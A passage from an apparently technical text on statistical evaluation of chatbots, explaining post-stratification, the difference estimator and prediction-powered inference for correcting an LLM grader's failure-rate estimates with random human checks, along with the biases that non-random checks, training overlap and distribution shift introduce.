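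The mix of prompts can then decide which model wins. Suppose model $a$ beats model $b$ in 65% of votes on programming and 40% of votes on writing. If 70% of the votes concern programming, $a$ wins 57.5% overall and ranks higher. For a company whose users ask about programming only 20% of the time, the figure is

$$0.2 \times 65\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 45\%,$$

so $b$ would be the better choice. This is post-stratification, with votes in place of survey answers. The company can get the proportions from its own usage logs.

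With hundreds of languages and tasks, many groups would have too few votes for this. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), Evan Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict each competing model's Bradley–Terry strength from the text of a prompt. A company can run its users' prompts through such a model and combine the predictions into a ranking for those users. This is the same as fitting an outcome model to volunteers and averaging its predictions over a reference sample, and it also requires ignorable selection. If long, confident replies impress Arena's visitors more than they impress the company's users, the new ranking will favour models that write such replies, even if the prompts match exactly.

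## Adding a small random sample

A company with a log of its own users' requests can draw some at random and ask people to judge the replies, instead of assuming that Arena's visitors judge replies as those users would. A few hundred such judgements can correct a much larger dataset collected in some other way, as long as the random sample records the outcome.

The speech recogniser shows why the random sample should record the outcome. The recogniser fails for 12% of the 3,000 older volunteers and 5% of the 7,000 younger ones, which gives an estimate of 7.1%, but the true rate among all users is 9.5%. If the developer draws 500 users at random and records only their ages, the sample confirms that about 30% of users are over 60, and the estimate stays at 7.1%. If people also listen to these users' requests, they will find that the recogniser fails for about 20% of the older ones. The developer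 no longer has to assume that selection is ignorable, because the random sample includes people who would never have volunteered, in the right proportion.

A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points on its own. Combining it with the larger dataset can sometimes reduce that margin without reintroducing the larger dataset's bias.

### The difference estimator

Let $f_k$ be a predicted outcome for unit $k$, from any source. The volunteers' data, for example, predict a failure rate of 12% for each older user and 5% for each younger one. The true average is the average prediction plus the average error:

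$$\bar{Y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in U} f_k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in U} (y_k - f_k).$$

The developer can calculate the first term exactly, because every user's age is on file. The second depends on outcomes, so the developer estimates it from the random sample $S$, dividing by the inclusion probabilities as Horvitz and Thompson did:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in U} f_k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in S} \frac{y_k - f_k}{\pi_k}.$$

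This is the difference estimator. The Horvitz–Thompson proof holds for any fixed list of numbers, including a list of prediction errors, so the second term is right on average however poor the predictions are. For the recogniser, the average prediction is 7.1%, and the random sample shows that this is about 2.4 points too low, so the estimate is 9.5%. The formula looks like the doubly robust estimator, but here the developer set the inclusion probabilities instead of estimating them.

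Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives the variance for a simple random sample of $n$ units as

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S_e^2}{n},$$

where $S_e^2$ is the variance of the prediction errors across the population. Predictions that are all too low by the same amount do no harm, because only the spread of the errors matters. The volunteers' predictions reduce the margin for the recogniser only from 2.6 points to 2.5, since a person's age says little about whether a particular request will fail.

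### Checking an automatic grader

A predictor that examines each case can help much more. Suppose a company has a log of 100,000 chatbot conversations from March. An automatic grader, which is a language model, flags 6% of them as failures. People then check 500 conversations drawn at random.

| | People find a failure | People find no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 25 | 5 | 30 |
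| Grader does not flag it | 15 | 455 | 470 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The grader misses a failure in 3% of conversations and raises a false alarm in 1%, so its figure is 2 points too low. The estimate is 6% + 3% − 1% = 8%. The error $y_k - f_k$ is 1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $0.03 + 0.01 - 0.02^2 = 0.0396$. The 95% margin is therefore

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0396}{500}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}.$$

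The 500 checks alone also give 8%, but with a margin of 2.4 points. Without the grader, the company would need about 930 checks to get the margin down to 1.7 points.

The gain comes from removing some of the chance variation in the sample. A random 500 might contain 40 flagged conversations instead of 30, which would probably make a plain count of failures too high. The difference estimator is much less sensitive to this because it uses the share of flagged conversations in all 100,000.

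### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers know this method as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, treat both the checked and the unchecked cases as draws from a wider distribution, which gives the interval

$$\hat{\mu} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_f}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of unchecked cases, and the extra term accounts for random variation in which of those cases the analyst has. For the grader, this term adds less than 0.01 points to the margin.

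For averages, PPI is the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Mozer traces this estimator to a 1976 article by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. PPI's main addition is a method for estimating other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

To test PPI, Angelopoulos and colleagues took datasets with known outcomes, hid most of the outcomes, and counted how many labelled examples each method needed to reach a given conclusion.

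| Conclusion | Labels alone | Labels and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain protein modifications are more common in disordered regions | 799 | 316 |
| More than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms | 449 | 189 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 35 | 21 |
| Income's link with private health insurance exceeds a set strength | 6,653 | 5,569 |

In all of these cases, treating the predictions as true outcomes gave an interval that missed the right answer.

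Poor predictions cannot bias the estimate, but they can widen the interval. If a grader flagged 6% of conversations at random, the margin would be 3.2 points, worse than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, adds a number $\lambda$ that controls how much the predictions count:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{y}_S + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_U - \bar{f}_S\right).$$

The bars denote averages over the random sample $S$ and the whole population $U$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The best value is the covariance of $y$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$. This ratio is 0.8 for the company's grader and zero for random flagging. Survey statisticians already had this version too, and called it the generalised regression estimator.

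| Grader | Share flagged | Estimate, on average | Margin with $\lambda = 1$ | Margin with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 3%, false alarms 1% | 6% | 8% | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Misses 0.5%, false alarms 0.5% | 8% | 8% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Flags 6% at random | 6% | 8% | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Flags everything | 100% | 8% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) proves that the estimate is exactly unbiased when the analyst fixes $\lambda$ in advance. Choosing $\lambda$ from the checked sample does little harm in large samples but can make the estimate worse in small ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, for normally distributed data, tuning $\lambda$ this way helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds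 $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of checks. This threshold is 0.04 for 500 checks and 0.24 for 20. The grader's correlation with the human checkers is 0.70, which is above both.

### Random draws from usage logs

A complete log is a sampling frame, so a company that keeps one can draw a random sample from it, as Neyman did with Polish districts. The company can give some conversations a higher chance of selection than others. Mozer recommends Neyman's allocation rule, which is to check more cases where prediction errors vary most. Suppose the grader can also mark cases as uncertain, and the company knows roughly from last month's checks where failures occur.

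| | Flagged | Not flagged, grader unsure | Not flagged, grader sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,000 | 10,000 | 84,000 |
| Failures | 5,000 | 2,160 | 840 |
| Conversations to check | 76 | 140 | 284 |
| Weight of each check | 79 | 71 | 296 |

With the same 500 checks, the margin falls from 1.7 points to about 1.3. If last month's figures are out of date, the estimate is somewhat less precise but still unbiased, because every conversation has a known chance of selection.

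Like any sample from a log, this one describes past requests, so the company has to keep drawing new samples. It also leaves out people who have given up on the chatbot.

Privacy rules can also exclude part of the log from human review. If users don't allow people to read 10% of the conversations, and the failure rate in the rest is 8%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 7.2% to 17.2%. If the company can still run the grader on the private conversations, it could narrow this range, but only by assuming something about the grader's errors in conversations that nobody can check.

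Finally, the method assumes that the human judgements are correct. If 10% of conversations fail and the checkers overlook a fifth of the failures, the estimate will centre on 8%, and further checks will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If checkers see the grader's verdict first and tend to agree with it, the measured errors will be too small, which can also make the interval misleadingly narrow.

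### Training on the checked sample

If the company also used its 500 checked conversations to train the grader, the grader would make fewer errors on them than on the rest of the log. The correction would then be too small and the interval too narrow.

Song and colleagues measured this effect using 46,418 observations of house prices. They estimated how prices relate to income and two other characteristics, using 1,000 labelled observations and a model. The model was trained either on 1,000 other observations or on both sets together. The table shows the results for income over 200 repetitions.

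| Method | 90% intervals containing the true value | Average width, compared with labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 89% | 100% |
| PPI, model trained on other observations | 94% | 101% |
| PPI++, model trained on other observations | 89% | 92% |
| PPI++, model trained on both sets | 51% | 32% |

The intervals in the last row miss the true value about half the time, even though that row looks by far the most precise. The real gain from these predictions was only 8%.

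If no separate training data exist, the analyst can use cross-fitting, as in some of the weighting methods described earlier. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) found that this consistently works better than setting aside part of the labelled data for training, but it does not guarantee a gain over using the labels alone. Song and colleagues sometimes got wider intervals in their tests than the labels alone gave, until they added an artificial variable to the model that predicted prices well.

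Dagdoug and Haziza show that cross-fitting requires less of the prediction model when the inclusion probabilities are known. The model's predictions must converge as the sample grows, but they can converge at any rate and need not converge to the truth. Methods that estimate the inclusion probabilities usually need both the inclusion model and the prediction model to improve fairly quickly.

### Checked samples that are not random

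All of these guarantees fail if the analyst treats the checked cases as a random sample when they are not. Suppose the company needs a user's permission before anyone reads a conversation, and users are half as likely to agree when the grader has missed a failure. Missed failures will then make up about 1.5% of the checked conversations instead of 3%, and the estimate will be 6.5% instead of 8%. Using the human checks alone would give 6.6%, so dropping the grader does not help.

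Song and colleagues produced the same problem in the housing data by making expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tried was biased, including the one that used only recorded prices, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

The same limitation applies to surveys. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) averages AI predictions based on a large file of people's characteristics, then corrects the average with answers from a human survey. The corrected estimate measures the same quantity as the survey's own average. If few people respond and those who do are unusual, both will be wrong in the same way.

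The bias is easier to remove when the chance of being checked depends only on recorded characteristics. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, give the example of a social media company that mainly checks comments from certain accounts, such as those with many followers. If the company set the probabilities, it can divide by them as before. If it checks one comment in 50 from large accounts and one in 500 from small ones, the weights are 50 and 500 for an estimate covering all comments, or 49 and 499 for one covering only unchecked comments.

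Zou and colleagues also cover the case where the selection probabilities are unknown and the analyst has to estimate them from the recorded characteristics. This estimation requires selection to be ignorable given those characteristics, so a checked sample of this kind no longer has the advantage of a random one.

### One correction for different groups

Even a random sample can mislead when an analyst uses a single correction to compare groups. Suppose the company compares two versions of its chatbot, and the new version's failures sound more confident and are harder for the grader to spot. The company checks equal numbers of conversations from each version.

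| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share the grader flags | 6% | 5% |
| True failure rate | 8% | 10% |
| Estimate with one shared correction of 3.5 points | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| Estimate with separate corrections of 2 and 5 points | 8% | 10% |

With the shared correction, the new version looks 1 point better when it is really 2 points worse. Mozer proves that this bias equals the difference between the grader's average errors in the two groups, so more checks do not reduce it. Estimating a separate correction for each group removes the bias but widens the margins, because each correction uses only half of the checks.

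### Unchecked data that have shifted

The checked and unchecked cases may also come from different populations. Mozer notes that the unchecked pool is often a convenience sample or a stream that changes over time. The grader can change too, because suppliers often update language models without notice. If one version graded the 500 checked conversations and a later version graded the rest, the measured errors may not apply to the rest. The company can avoid this by grading both sets with the same version.

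Angelopoulos and colleagues offer corrections for two kinds of shift. For covariate shift, they apply importance weighting to the checked cases, which requires known weights. For label shift, they use the grader's error rates among failures and successes, which stay the same when only the frequency of failures changes. In March, the grader flagged 62.5% of failures (25 of 40) and 1.1% of successes (5 of 460). If it flags 9% of April's conversations, the April failure rate $q$ satisfies

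$$0.09 = 0.625\,q + 0.011\,(1 - q),$$

so $q$ is about 12.9%. Adding March's correction of 2 points to April's 9% would give only 11%, because the grader misses more failures when there are more to miss.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the second correction on plankton images. They used labelled images from 2013 to estimate how much plankton an underwater camera recorded in 2014, and their interval contained the hand-labelled figure. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends this kind of correction to other estimands by modelling how much more or less common each outcome has become.

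In *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression*, Zhang, Ye and Li (2026) estimate regression coefficients when the inputs shift. They prove that PPI gains nothing in linear regression if the predictor is also linear, because the correction cancels the predictions exactly. Their alternative uses the predictor to fill in the missing outcomes, then corrects the resulting fit with the labelled data. Its intervals remain valid when the unlabelled inputs shift.

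None of these corrections would be reliable if April's chatbot started failing in a new way that the grader could not recognise. The share of flagged conversations might hardly change, and March's checks would contain no examples of the new failure. A random sample from April would include such failures in proportion to how often they occur.
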